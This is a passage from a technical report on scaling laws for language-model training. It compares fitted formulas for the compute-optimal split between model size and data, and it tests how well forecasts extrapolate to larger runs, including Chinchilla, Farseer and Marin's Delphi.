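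To find out which trend the runs support, they estimated the best split without a scaling law. At the best split, the slopes of log loss against log N and log D are equal, so they measured both slopes across the grid in two ways and looked for where the slopes matched. First, they fitted a small polynomial to the runs nearest each point and read the slopes from its coefficients. Second, they fitted one smooth surface to all the runs with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes nearby points have similar losses, and differentiated the surface. The best ratio fell with compute as C^(−0.15) with the polynomials and C^(−0.14) with the Gaussian process.

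Within the range of the runs, this is good evidence against the additive fit's nearly flat trend. Beyond that range, the estimates depend on a formula too, because Videau and colleagues extended each one with a power law. The estimates' agreement with the coupled fit at 2 × 10^25 operations therefore depends on the assumption that the trend keeps following that power law.

That assumption has to hold far beyond the fitted runs. Videau and colleagues describe 2 × 10^25 operations as one order of magnitude beyond the data, but the largest run in the Farseer grid took 4.1 × 10^21, so the target is about 4,900 times larger, or 3.7 orders of magnitude. They also had seven larger runs that they left out of the fit, with up to 25 billion parameters and 453 billion tokens. Even a run that combined those two maximums would take only about 7 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/300 of the target.

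The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the disagreement. Its main text gives a 100-fold gap at frontier scale in one place and roughly 10-fold in another, and the appendix gives more than 10-fold. The predicted ratios, 380 tokens per parameter for the additive fit and 20 to 40 for the coupled one, differ by a factor of 10 to 19. With the reported exponents, the gap grows only as C^0.14, so it would not reach 100-fold until the compute budget was at least 100,000 times larger. Much of the gap already exists at the largest run in the grid, before any extrapolation. There, the same trends give about 290 tokens per parameter for the additive fit and 50 to 100 for the coupled one.

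In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the Farseer models and fitted a third formula to them, with nine constants, in which both the size of the data term and its exponent depend on N. According to their analysis, about 20 tokens per parameter is best only for budgets of around 10^20 to 10^21 operations, and the best ratio rises steadily at larger budgets. They point out that recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 also use higher ratios. This is weak support for the formula, because developers often train a smaller model for longer than the compute-optimal split suggests, so that it is cheaper to run. Videau and colleagues could not get the nine-constant law to fit as well as their own, and think this may be partly because that law is harder to optimise.

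On SK-Grid, the coupled form's trend reverses and the best ratio rises with compute. Videau and colleagues conclude that coupling changes the best split at large scale, but that the direction depends on the data and the architecture. The training recipe may matter too. They warn that a badly tuned grid could weaken the measured interaction between N and D or shift the best ratio, and they set SK-Grid's learning rate and batch size with a rule refitted to their own setup. A developer with a new recipe has to measure the direction on runs that use it.

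### The Kaplan and Chinchilla dispute

The best-known disagreement about the split is between Kaplan and colleagues, who found in 2020 that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, and Hoffmann and colleagues, who put the exponent at about 0.5 in 2022. With 1,000 times the compute, the Kaplan rule gives a model about 155 times larger, trained on only 6.5 times as much data, while the Hoffmann rule increases both about 32-fold. Chinchilla, a model trained by the Hoffmann rule, outperformed larger models, and developers largely adopted the rule.

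This disagreement differed from the one over Farseer because the two teams had trained different models with different recipes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* summarises two attempts to explain it. Pearce and Song (2024) traced much of the gap to Kaplan and colleagues' parameter count, which left out the embedding, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. In the same year, *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, by Porian and colleagues, traced it to three differences: how to count the compute used by the model's last layer, how long the learning rate takes to rise at the start of training, and whether researchers retune the optimiser at each scale.

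Whether the embedding is counted matters because it is a larger share of a small model than of a big one. Leaving it out reduces the parameter counts of small models proportionally more, so the models appear to span a wider range of sizes for the same fall in loss, and the fitted α comes out too low. Pearce and Song found that α was 0.135 without the embedding and 0.366 with it. With a data exponent of 0.37, from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla runs, the formula for the best split gives N ∝ C^0.73 and N ∝ C^0.50, the two disputed results. The calculation mixes constants from different studies, so the close match is partly luck, but it shows how much a counting convention can change the predicted split.

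*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* deliberately produced the same effect by adding a constant to the parameter count of every Chinchilla model, or subtracting one from it. The constants were as large as about 40 million, nearly the size of the smallest model. The fitted α ranged from 0.199 to 0.481, while the data exponent showed no clear trend. With a data exponent of 0.37, the best ratio of tokens to parameters would fall as C^(−0.30) at the lowest α and rise as C^0.13 at the highest.

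Tuning can also distort the exponent. If researchers use the same optimiser settings at every scale, the extra loss from badly tuned runs bends the curves, and this bend is fitted as an effect of N or D. Zhao and Ren separate this effect from real drift in the best split. On the Chinchilla runs, their corrections lowered the exponent for N from 0.67, estimated on a small pilot set, to 0.56 and then 0.53. They report that this removed 57 and 76 per cent of the regret at high compute, where regret is the extra loss from choosing the wrong split.

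### Fitting parabolas to equal-compute slices

Many laboratories find the best split without fitting a loss formula. They choose several compute budgets, train models of different sizes at each one, and plot loss against the logarithm of model size, which gives a U-shaped curve for each budget. They fit a parabola to each curve and take its lowest point as the best model size for that budget. They then fit a straight line to the best sizes against compute on log-log axes. Hoffmann and colleagues introduced this as the second of their three methods (the third was to fit the additive form to all the runs at once), and Meta and DeepSeek have also used it.

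Czech and colleagues show that the method is biased even when the losses come from an additive law with no noise. If α and β differ, the slice is steeper on one side of its minimum than on the other. A parabola is symmetrical, so its lowest point falls slightly to one side of the true minimum. The shift is the same at every budget, so the line through the minima has the right slope but the wrong intercept.

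The error grows with the difference between the exponents and with the range of model sizes in each slice. Czech and colleagues tested slices from 1/16 to 16 times the best size. The parabolas underestimated the best number of tokens at 10^24 operations by 5 per cent with exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, and by 23 per cent when one exponent was three times the other. Narrower slices, from half to twice the best size, reduced these errors to 0.3 and 1.7 per cent.

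Researchers have to choose each slice before they know the best model size, so a slice may be off-centre. The parabola's minimum then shifts towards the middle of the slice, and the shift is largest for narrow slices. If the slices drift further off-centre as the budget grows, the slope of the final line is also wrong, and the error grows with extrapolation. This drift, combined with very unequal exponents, produced errors of up to 35 per cent. Czech and colleagues found visible signs of off-centre slices and drift in the published plots for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek.

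They then read the Llama 3 losses off Meta's published plot and fitted them with both parabolas and the additive form. The parabolas gave an exponent of 0.537 for the best number of tokens, the same as Meta had reported. At 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the budget of the largest Llama 3 model, the parabolas put the best number of tokens about 60 per cent higher than the additive form did. If the additive form is right, training with the parabolas' split wastes 6.5 per cent of the budget, or about $1.4 million (90 per cent interval $0.4 million to $2.9 million).

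In a simulation of the same surface, letting the slices drift to three times the best value wasted only 0.2 per cent, so the real slices must have had other faults. Czech and colleagues removed runs that lay far to one side of each minimum and whole slices that were too flat to show one. The two methods then agreed almost exactly on Llama 3, and on the Chinchilla runs the estimated waste at Chinchilla's own budget fell from 38 to 12.5 per cent.

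The calculations of these penalties all treat the additive surface as the true one, which Czech and colleagues list as a limitation. If a coupled law or the nine-constant law were closer to the truth, both methods could be wrong about the split. The Llama 3 result still matters for forecasts, because it means two standard procedures applied to the same ten compute budgets can differ by 60 per cent even when they use the same functional form.

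### What a wrong split costs

A large error in the recommended ratio has a surprisingly small effect on the loss. Schaeffer and colleagues derive the cost for pass rates, and the same algebra applies to the additive form for loss. The balance αA/N^α = βB/D^β means that, at the best split, the model-size and data terms contribute to the excess loss in the proportion β to α. Suppose a developer trains a model r times too large. With the same budget, it sees r times too little data. The model-size term is then multiplied by r^(−α) and the data term by r^β, so the excess loss is multiplied by

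P = [β/(α+β)] × r^(−α) + [α/(α+β)] × r^β.

At the best split, excess loss falls with compute C as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), so a mistake that multiplies the excess loss by P is equivalent to losing a factor of P^((α+β)/(αβ)) in compute.

If N is r times too large and D is r times too small, the ratio D/N is r² times too small. If the ratio is wrong by a factor of 10, r is √10, or about 3.2. The table gives the penalty when α and β are both 0.3, which makes it the same whether the ratio is too high or too low.

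| Ratio D/N wrong by | Increase in excess loss | Extra compute needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.5% | 1.04 times |
| 10 times | 6% | 1.5 times |
| 100 times | 25% | 4.4 times |

The formula also reproduces Czech and colleagues' estimate for Llama 3. Training on 60 per cent too many tokens means using a model 1.6 times too small, which wastes about 6 per cent of the compute budget when the exponents are 0.3.

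These increases apply only to the excess loss, so the total loss changes much less. In Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, a model of Chinchilla's size has an excess loss of about 0.23, so a ratio that is wrong by a factor of 10 adds about 0.014 to a loss of 1.9. Ladders determine the best ratio poorly because the loss changes so little with the ratio. On a ladder run with a loss of 2.5 and a floor of 1.8, a ratio that is wrong by a factor of 2 adds only about 0.004, which is roughly twice the usual seed noise, and imperfect tuning could easily change the loss by as much.

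The coupled form gives the same conversion into compute. It raises the penalty P to the power k, but its excess loss also falls k times as fast with compute on a log-log plot, so k cancels. The disagreement over Farseer can therefore be measured in compute. If the coupled fit is right and a developer follows the additive fit to 380 tokens per parameter, the run uses 1.5 to 2 times the compute needed to reach the same loss, depending on whether the best ratio is 40 or 20. If the additive fit is right and the developer trains at 30 tokens per parameter, the run uses about 1.5 times the compute needed. A ratio of about 107, midway between 30 and 380 on a logarithmic scale, would use only 10 to 15 per cent more compute than needed whichever form is right, so a developer who can't tell which is right would do well to choose a ratio somewhere in the middle.

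Schaeffer and colleagues also show that if a developer keeps the ratio of data to model size fixed while the best ratio changes with scale, the excess loss eventually falls only as C^(−α/2) or C^(−β/2), whichever is slower. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, the exponent is about 0.14, instead of 0.155 for the best ratio, so the penalty is small at first but grows with scale.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* asks whether developers can still rely on the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. It found that the published parameter counts of the Chinchilla models differ from those the standard formula gives for their published dimensions, by 7.4 per cent on average and by up to 15.2 per cent. Modifying the formula for one type of layer reproduces 44 of the 50 published counts. Refitting the additive form with each of the three sets of counts gave no significant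 difference in any of the five constants, and the best ratio stayed near 20. The ratio fell by 0.6 to 1.2 tokens per parameter for each tenfold increase in compute, and fell least with the standard counts.

The same work then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changes the level of the best ratio but leaves it flat across budgets. Random errors made the confidence intervals for the ratio about ten times wider. Stretching or compressing the range of sizes was more serious. Raising the counts to a power s (relative to their average) divides the fitted α by s, so a flat ratio instead falls with budget if s is above 1 and rises if s is below 1. The work concluded that the rule holds despite sizeable errors, which is true for the kind of count errors that actually occurred. But all these tests fitted the additive form to the Chinchilla runs,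 where the coupled form is nearly additive, so they do not show whether the rule would hold on a grid with stronger coupling, such as Farseer.

### When the data runs out

So far, this section has assumed that the developer can always get more text, but frontier developers may soon be unable to. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, cite an estimate that training datasets would match the total stock of public human-written text in 2026. Once D can't grow, all further compute should go into N according to the additive form, because a larger model always has a lower predicted loss. In practice, large models trained on little data start to memorise it, and their loss on new text rises.

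Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a form that can represent this. It treats the number of different training examples, D, and the total number the model sees, T, as separate quantities. T is larger than D if the model goes through the data more than once. Their formula is

L = E + (L0 − E) × h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ.

L0 is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, which for a language model is the logarithm of the number of possible tokens. The three terms in h measure how undersized, undertrained and overfitted the model is. When all three are small, h/(1 + h) is almost equal to h. With abundant data and a single pass through it, the formula then reduces to the additive form.

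The overfitting term grows with N, which changes the best model size completely. Suppose compute is unlimited, so that T can be as large as the developer likes and the undertraining term vanishes. The best N balances the other two terms, as N and D did at the start of this section:

αa/N^α = γc × N^γ/D^δ.

Solving this gives a best size proportional to D^(δ/(α+γ)), which does not depend on compute. Beyond that size, more parameters raise the lowest achievable loss, even with unlimited training. With the example constants that Bryant and Liu use (α = 0.34, γ = 0.5, δ = 1), the best size grows as D^1.19, so it is about 15 times larger with ten times the data.

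When Bryant and Liu trained networks on all 60,000 images of handwritten digits in MNIST, the best size was around 250,000 parameters, and larger networks did worse. They also fitted their formula and five others to nine sets of runs, including the Chinchilla and Farseer runs, and used each formula to predict held-out runs with more compute or more data than the runs in the fit. Theirs had the lowest error in 16 of 18 comparisons. The exceptions were the high-compute runs on a collection of simple children's stories and the high-data runs on MNIST.

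Since the form separates new data from repeated data, it can also account for the price of data. In an invented example with a fixed total budget, if data is free, the best choice is a model of 5.2 billion parameters trained once on 320 billion tokens. If data costs as much relative to compute as expert labels or physical simulations, the best choice is a model of 210 million parameters trained on 860 million tokens, repeated about 1,250 times. The predicted loss then rises from 2.14 to 2.66, and data takes up 86 per cent of the spending. These numbers depend on overfitting constants that Bryant and Liu picked for illustration, so only the direction of the change applies to real projects.

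Other formulas for repeated data disagree about what happens at large compute budgets. An earlier law by Muennighoff and colleagues discounts repeated tokens but never treats them as harmful, so it predicts that extra passes and extra parameters always help. A law by Lovelace and colleagues adds a penalty that grows with model size and the number of passes, but is zero when the model reads the data only once. With enough compute, that law therefore favors a single pass with an ever larger model. Bryant and Liu's law predicts that the same choice eventually produces a model that has learned nothing useful.

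Baron and colleagues tested the forms on data-limited runs of their own and generally found that the Lovelace law fitted best. Their main objection to both this law and Bryant and Liu's is that each was fitted to runs that used the same training settings at every scale. One such setting is weight decay, which reduces overfitting by pulling parameters towards zero. Baron and colleagues found that the best weight decay grows as about N^0.40 and as R^0.66, where R is the number of passes. A large model trained with a small model's settings therefore overfits more than it has to, and the best model size probably looks smaller than it is.

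With 100 million different tokens and the earlier recipe, the lowest loss was 3.35, at 10^19 operations, and the predicted loss then rose with further compute. Better settings and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered it to 3.27 at the same budget and below 3.20 at 10^20 operations. Training more models to average used the extra compute without the overfitting that comes from enlarging a single model, and the loss kept falling as the budget grew. Bryant and Liu treat their constants as specific to one recipe and advise refitting them whenever the recipe changes.

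## Testing the formulas on larger runs

Formulas that fit the smaller runs equally well predict different losses for larger runs, so researchers can use larger runs to choose between them. They fit each formula to the smaller runs only, then compare its predictions for the larger runs with the losses those runs reached. The larger runs usually exist already, and researchers leave them out of the fit.

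The five invented runs allow a small test of this kind. When fitted to the four smallest runs, the pure power law predicts a loss of 2.29 for the fifth, which is 2.8 per cent below the true 2.36. The offset law with a floor of 1.5 predicts a loss 0.9 per cent too low. When the two laws were fitted to all five runs, their largest errors were only 1.2 and 0.5 per cent, because fitting adjusts a law to every run included.

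A formula that predicts the held-out runs well works from the scale of the largest fitted run up to that of the largest held-out run, but the trend could still break at larger scales. The comparison also covers only the formulas that researchers chose to include. The test is weaker if they can see the held-out losses while choosing the formula, the number of breaks or the runs to drop. Publishing the forecast before training the larger run prevents this.

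A short test can also favour the wrong formula. Zhao and Ren fitted two formulas to 221 of the Chinchilla runs, all with at most 4 billion parameters, and used them to predict 23 runs with larger models. A power law missed by 1.34 per cent on average, while a surface that is quadratic in the logarithms of its inputs missed by 0.79 per cent. But every quadratic eventually changes direction. When log loss is modelled as a quadratic in log compute, the best fit to the five invented runs matches them all to within 0.04 per cent. It predicts the run at 1,000 units to within 0.9 per cent, against 2.3 per cent for the law with a floor of 1.5. Its predicted loss then starts to rise at about 19,000 units. At 100,000 units it is 9 per cent too high, while the law with a floor of 1.5 is 7 per cent too low.

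### The broken power law against four rivals

In 2022 Caballero and colleagues tested the broken power law against four rivals on a public set of 72 image curves and 20 language curves, fitting each form only to the smaller scales. An image curve records a model's error rate on a new classification task, learned from a few examples per class, as the model is pretrained on more and more photographs. The table gives the four rivals, where y is the measured error and x the quantity being scaled, and the share of curves on which each form extrapolated best. The last column gives the average error in the logarithm of y from Lee and colleagues, who refitted all five forms to the same image curves in 2025.

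| Form | Formula | Best on image curves | Best on language curves | Image error in the refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | y = a × x^(−b) | 2.8% | 10% | 0.105 |
| Offset power law | y = a × x^(−b) + c | 4.2% | 5% | 0.082 |
| Shifted power law | y = a × (1/x + d)^b + c | 9.7% | 10% | 0.062 |
| Alabdulmohsin's formula | (y − c)/(y0 − y)^a = b × x^(−k) | 13.9% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Broken power law | see the first section | 69.4% | 75% | 0.041 |

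(Lee and colleagues left the constant c out of the shifted form.)

The broken law wins on 69 per cent of the curves, but in the refit its average error is almost the same as that of Alabdulmohsin's formula. A count of wins doesn't show how narrow they are. The two comparisons also differ in who did the fitting. Caballero and colleagues fitted their own form and took the rivals' results from the team that assembled the benchmark, so differences in fitting method may account for some of the margin.

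The pure, offset and shifted laws also had weaknesses. On several curves their errors are exactly the same, which suggests that the fits set the extra constants to zero because the small scales showed no flattening. On one of these curves, which plots the error of a large image network learning to recognise 200 bird species from ten examples each, all three laws missed by about 9 per cent and the broken law by under 2 per cent. The broken law mostly loses this advantage on curves of language-model loss. Lee and colleagues found an error there of 0.014 for the pure law, 0.0016 for the broken law and 0.0010 for the offset law, so the floor reduces the error but the break doesn't.

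The 2022 test favours a form with breaks in one respect. Unless they state otherwise, Caballero and colleagues show the part of each curve around a single break, which they located by fitting the smaller scales. The test therefore measures how well the form continues a curve after a break that is already visible in the fitted points. A break that lies wholly beyond the fitted runs is harder to predict, and the same group returned to that problem four years later.

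*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extended the broken law to several inputs at once, such as model size, amount of data, training steps and learning rate. In the new formula, the point where the curve breaks along one input can depend on the values of the others. This formula extrapolated best on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. Neither the additive form nor Muennighoff and colleagues' version of it for repeated data came first on any task. The new formula's error in predicting the logarithm of the original Chinchilla losses was 0.004, compared with 0.017 for the additive form.

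The other rivals were three simplified versions of the same formula. With enough breaks, they can approximate any smooth surface just as closely, so extra flexibility does not explain the result. The versions differ in how strictly they constrain the surface, for example in how the loss levels off when one input limits the others. Constraints that match real behaviour seem to matter more for extrapolation than the ability to fit any shape.

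Caballero and colleagues also looked for the limit of such forecasts in a small network that learns a parity task, where the loss does not improve for the first few hundred training steps and then drops. When fitted to points that each averaged more than 100 seeds, the formula predicted the later behaviour accurately. They then replaced the runs with a noiseless simulation, equivalent to averaging over infinitely many seeds. Even then, the formula extrapolated past a break only when the fitted points lay close enough to it, so better measurement extends the limit but does not remove it.

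### Forecasts that state their own uncertainty

A Bayesian forecast gives a probability for every possible loss instead of a single number, so a held-out run tests both the best guess and the stated uncertainty.

The network that Lee and colleagues trained on synthetic curves made accurate best guesses. Its average error on the image curves was 0.028, against 0.041 for the best form fitted by ordinary means. Choshen and colleagues released a collection of more than 1,000 language-model curves in 2024. On the 192 of these where the broken law had the largest error, the network had the lowest error, 0.027. Alabdulmohsin's formula came next among the single forms, with 0.041.

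Lee and colleagues also trained versions of the network on narrower collections of invented curves, to measure how much accuracy the network loses when trained on a wider range. The table gives the error in the logarithm of the result.

| Invented curves used in training | Image curves | Language curves | Curves with double descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth falls only | 0.038 | 0.015 | 0.071 |
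| Also breaks | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.051 |
| Also breaks and temporary rises | 0.028 | 0.019 | 0.033 |

Allowing formulas with temporary rises, as well as smooth falls, halved the error on the double-descent curves but made forecasts for the simpler language curves about a quarter worse. Widening the list of forms as a precaution therefore makes forecasts less accurate when the true curve is simple.

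Bukkapatnam and Karuturi point out in *Conformalized Scaling Laws* that ordinary confidence intervals assume the formula is correct and the errors follow a bell curve, and that extrapolation systematically violates both assumptions. In a simulation modelled on the Pythia runs, these intervals contained the true loss less often than their stated probability when compute was outside the fitted range.

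### Predicting the most expensive Farseer runs

For language models, the main competing formulas are the additive and coupled forms. Videau and colleagues tested them as a laboratory would use them. They sorted the Farseer runs into 14 groups, each with a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, and held out the eight runs in each group that used the most compute, 112 in all. They then fitted each formula once to all the remaining runs.

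As a baseline, they also fitted a separate offset power law in compute to each group, the method DeepSeek used to forecast its own runs. Each of these power laws has to fit only one ratio, which is easier, but the baseline can't be used to find the best ratio. The errors below are average percentage errors in the predicted loss.

| Form | Few tokens per parameter (1.8 to 7) | Near the best ratio (10 to 40) | Many tokens per parameter (56 to 158) | All 112 runs |
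|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1.52 | 3.47 | 1.94 | 2.34 |
| Farseer form, nine constants | 0.46 | 1.20 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Coupled | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Separate power law for each ratio | 1.32 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

The additive form does worst in the middle band, where developers who follow the usual advice would train. Its R² on the larger runs in that band was 0.47, compared with 0.995 inside the range of the fitted runs.

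In the coupled fit, the loss falls only as about the 0.07th power of compute, with almost no floor, so a 3.5 per cent error in the loss corresponds to a factor of about 1.6 in compute. The coupled form's own error of 0.9 per cent in that band corresponds to a difference of about 13 per cent in compute.

The coupled form's lead is less certain further beyond the fitted runs. On the seven larger Farseer runs that Videau and colleagues had left out of the fit, the additive form missed by 2.46 per cent, the nine-constant form by 2.43 and the coupled form by 2.31, and these differences are no larger than the variation between repeated fits. On three runs at about 10^22 operations, ten times the maximum of their own grid, the errors were 5.17, 3.98 and 0.70 per cent in the same order. On Farseer, though, the coupled form's advantage shrank to almost nothing at the largest distance, which matters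 most for forecasting a commercial model.

Work on another set of runs points to the same weakness in the additive form. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) starts from an additive fit and trains a neural network to correct it. At the largest held-out model size, about 1.1 billion parameters, the additive formula predicts too high a loss, and the network's correction can raise the prediction further. Overestimating the loss makes a larger run look less worthwhile than it is.

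### Delphi and the 300-fold forecast

Most of these tests cover a factor of about ten in compute. A few go much further, and the most impressive used Delphi, a suite of language models from the open Marin project. Its smaller runs are one of the four ladders on which Mlodozeniec and Frei measured the spread among additive fits. Will Held and the Marin community fitted a scaling law to runs of up to 3.6 × 10^20 operations and registered a forecast of the final loss for a run of 10^23, nearly 300 times larger. They then trained a model with 25 billion parameters on 628 billion tokens, and its loss was within 0.2 per cent of the forecast.

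Delphi's 0.2 per cent error in loss is small even when converted into compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' constants give a log-log slope of loss against compute of about 0.024 at 10^23 operations. If Delphi's slope is similar, its error is equivalent to about 9 per cent of the compute. Mlodozeniec and Frei found 14-fold to 146-fold gaps in compute between equally good fits, also at 300 times the largest run. At the same slope, those gaps correspond to differences in loss of roughly 6 to 13 per cent, at least 30 times Delphi's error.

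The two results are compatible. If the true curve lies within the spread, one of the tied fits must be nearly right. The laboratory still has to choose a fit without knowing which one that is, though there are reasons an ordinary choice might be better than a random one.

One reason is that the extreme curves came from a deliberate search for them. A standard fitting procedure starts from values that earlier studies of language models found plausible and often stays near them, as the refits of the Chinchilla law showed. That is a flaw when measuring the constants, but if language models resemble one another, it also adds useful information that the ladder lacks. Another reason is that Delphi's recipe fixes the model size for each compute budget, so the law had to predict the loss only for those combinations of size and compute. This is similar to the middle band of the Farseer test, where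 the separate power laws did best.

The recipe probably helped as well. Every Delphi run follows the same rules, including one that multiplies the learning rate by (T0/T)^0.3 when a run trains on T tokens instead of a reference amount T0 of 2.5 billion. Each tenfold increase in tokens therefore halves the learning rate, and in the largest run this correction reduces it to about a fifth of the reference value. The optimiser also holds the size of most weight matrices fixed, so there is no weight decay to retune. If these rules keep every run about equally well tuned, the results across the ladder reflect the effect of scale without an extra bend from mistuned runs, so they are smoother and fewer wrong curves fit them.

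In *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, David Hall (2026), who helped to start Marin, credits the accurate forecasts largely to the recipe, with its smooth scaling laws and settings that transfer reliably from small models to large ones. For an earlier Marin model with 32 billion parameters, the team guessed the settings, the loss repeatedly spiked during training, and they had to change the architecture partway through. No ladder could have predicted that run's final loss, because no smaller run had followed the same path.

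This is one team's judgment of its own work, and it doesn't separate the recipe's effect from a lucky fit. A cleaner test would be to build two ladders, one with the scaling rules and one with fixed settings, and compare their forecasts for the same large run. Marin's repeated-seed runs at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 operations could also provide the noise estimate that most ladders lack, and show how many of the tied curves a stricter tolerance would reject.

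*Predict before you train* (2026) offers some support from a different field. It fitted a scaling law to models of particle-collision data, using 136 combinations of compute budget and model size, none above 3 × 10^18 operations. For each combination, the researchers tried several learning rates and seeds and kept the run with the lowest loss. They then trained five more models with up to 113 times the largest compute used in the fit. The predictions missed by 0.26 per cent on average and 0.66 per cent at worst. Like Delphi, this work took unusual care over tuning. It searched for good settings instead of calculating them with a rule.

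Errors are larger in less orderly settings. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law for repeated data to models of 14 and 30 million parameters, then predicted the loss of models with 60 to 600 million, some of which were trained on the same data 64 times. The root mean square error in the logarithm of the loss was 0.048 on the fitted runs and 0.079 on the held-out ones. The paper calls this a clean transfer to larger scale, but a typical error of about 8 per cent in loss would hide the difference between most of the rival formulas in this report.

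Marin has since forecast larger and less conventional models. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, reports that two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, finished within 1 per cent of their target losses. At the slope used above, a 1 per cent error in loss corresponds to a difference of up to about 50 per cent in compute, so these forecasts were good but much less exact than Delphi's. Both runs also took around 10^23 operations, so they repeat the test at the same scale.

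The next model does extend it, with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any token. It finished pretraining on 5 November 2026, after 18 trillion tokens. Counting only active parameters, pretraining took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, or 25 times as many as Delphi's largest run. In September, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public forecast of the model's score on Paloma, a standard benchmark. Hall wrote that month that the run was following the predictions.

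Larry Dial, who led the design of this model, describes faults that would have spoiled any forecast, because scaling laws don't account for software faults or for instabilities that appear only in longer runs. In about one run in ten, a numerical error made the size of the model's output layer collapse roughly once in 10,000 steps. Short runs would usually avoid this, but the 535-billion-parameter run had about 390,000 steps. Another fault appeared only when the team raised the learning rate a fifth above the planned value. The largest gradient spikes then grew from about 6 times the median to about 60 times.

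Despite Delphi's success, accuracy remains harder to predict than loss. Delphi's benchmark scores stay near chance below about 10^21 operations, and every run used for fitting was smaller than that. Marin therefore first forecast a smoother quantity, such as the probability the model gives to the right answer, and then converted it into accuracy with a curve fitted to other people's models. This assumes that the curve also fits Delphi, which the 0.2 per cent error in loss does not test.

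### Choosing the next run

Most developers can't afford to test every fit at 300 times the scale of their largest run, so they have to choose the one or few runs that would best distinguish between their fits.

In the five-run example, a larger next run separates the wrong laws from the true curve by a wider margin but takes more compute. A simple way to weigh the two uses S, the sum of squared errors in units of the noise σ. If a wrong curve misses a run by a gap g, that run adds about (g/σ)² to the curve's S, so g² divided by the run's compute is proportional to the evidence gained per unit of compute.

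| Compute of the next run | Pure law misses by | Floor of 1.5 misses by | Evidence against a floor of 1.5 per unit of compute (1,000 units = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (a repeat of the largest) | 1.1% | 0.4% | 26 |
| 316 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 92 |
| 1,000 | 7.0% | 2.3% | 100 |
| 3,160 | 10.9% | 3.4% | 72 |
| 10,000 | 15.1% | 4.7% | 42 |

A test run about 10 times the size of the largest fitted run gives the most information about the formulas for the compute it uses, and one only 3 times the size is nearly as good. Repeating the largest run or training one at 100 times its size gives little information for the compute.

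Noise still sets a minimum size for the test run. If the only noise were the variation of about 0.1 per cent between seeds, the run at 316 units would be enough to tell the formulas apart, with a third of the compute of the run at 1,000 units. If imperfect tuning adds errors of 1 per cent, a gap of 1.2 per cent is too small to be good evidence, and even at 1,000 units the gap is only 2.3 standard deviations. The run at 1,000 units would take nearly seven times as much compute as the whole original ladder. It would also fail to rule out the quadratic curve from the start of this section, which would miss the result by 0.9 per cent.

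In practice, there are more than two candidate formulas and the runs vary in more than one dimension, so researchers have begun to automate the choice of runs. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of possible runs, the compute each one needs, and a region of high-compute runs whose loss needs predicting. Its method estimates the uncertainty of the forecasts in that region and repeatedly picks the runs that are most useful for reducing it. On a varied set of scaling-law problems, the method did better than classical methods of experimental design. It often came close to the accuracy of a fit to every available run while using about 10 per cent of the total training budget.

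Lee and colleagues tried a simpler rule with their Bayesian network. They started with four points from a curve and repeatedly added the point where the network's prediction was most uncertain. Its forecasts for the remaining points improved steadily and were much better overall than those of the Bayesian versions of the single forms. But the rule ignores how much compute a run takes, so it could choose one that uses the whole budget. It also depends on a good estimate of uncertainty. If every candidate form predicts similar values over a range of the curve, the rule gives no reason to train a run there, even though the curve might break in that range.

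The largest run in the fit needs particular care. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* follows Delphi models through further training on mathematical text. It fits an offset law to runs from 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 operations and checks it on runs at 10^21 and 10^22. Readers can remove runs from the fit, starting with the largest, and see how the forecast changes. Removing the largest run makes the forecasts worse, and the fit breaks down as more are removed.

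When model size and data both vary, Videau and colleagues propose training only the smallest models, on varying amounts of data, and the shortest runs, across all model sizes. On Farseer, these two edges of the grid took about a tenth of the full grid's compute. The smallest models mostly determine how loss falls with data, and the shortest runs mostly determine how it falls with model size.

The coupled form lost little accuracy from the saving. Its error rose from 0.47 to 0.89 per cent for larger models and from 0.88 to 1.35 per cent for more data. On the seven runs beyond the grid, its error fell from 2.31 to 1.51 per cent, although the result varied a good deal between repeated fits. The same saving made the additive form much less accurate. Its error on those seven runs rose from 2.46 to 9.82 per cent. On the three largest runs of Videau and colleagues' own grid, its error reached 14.63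 per cent, compared with 1.15 per cent for the coupled form.

Training just the edges of the grid therefore works only if the formula correctly describes how model size and data interact. The edge runs can't test this, because none of them trains a large model on a lot of data. Zhao and Ren advise checking a fit on held-out scales and repeated seeds, and looking for a trend in its errors, before committing a larger budget to it. For an edge design, that check needs a run with both a large model and a lot of data. A developer who saves nine-tenths of the grid's compute can use some of the savings for this run, and should write down each formula's prediction before training it.

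## Turning the spread into a compute forecast

Most people who consult a scaling law want a date or a price. To get one, a forecaster picks a target, such as a benchmark score, and estimates the loss a model needs to reach it. The fitted law then gives the compute needed to reach that loss, and projections of spending and chip prices give the year when somebody could afford that much compute.

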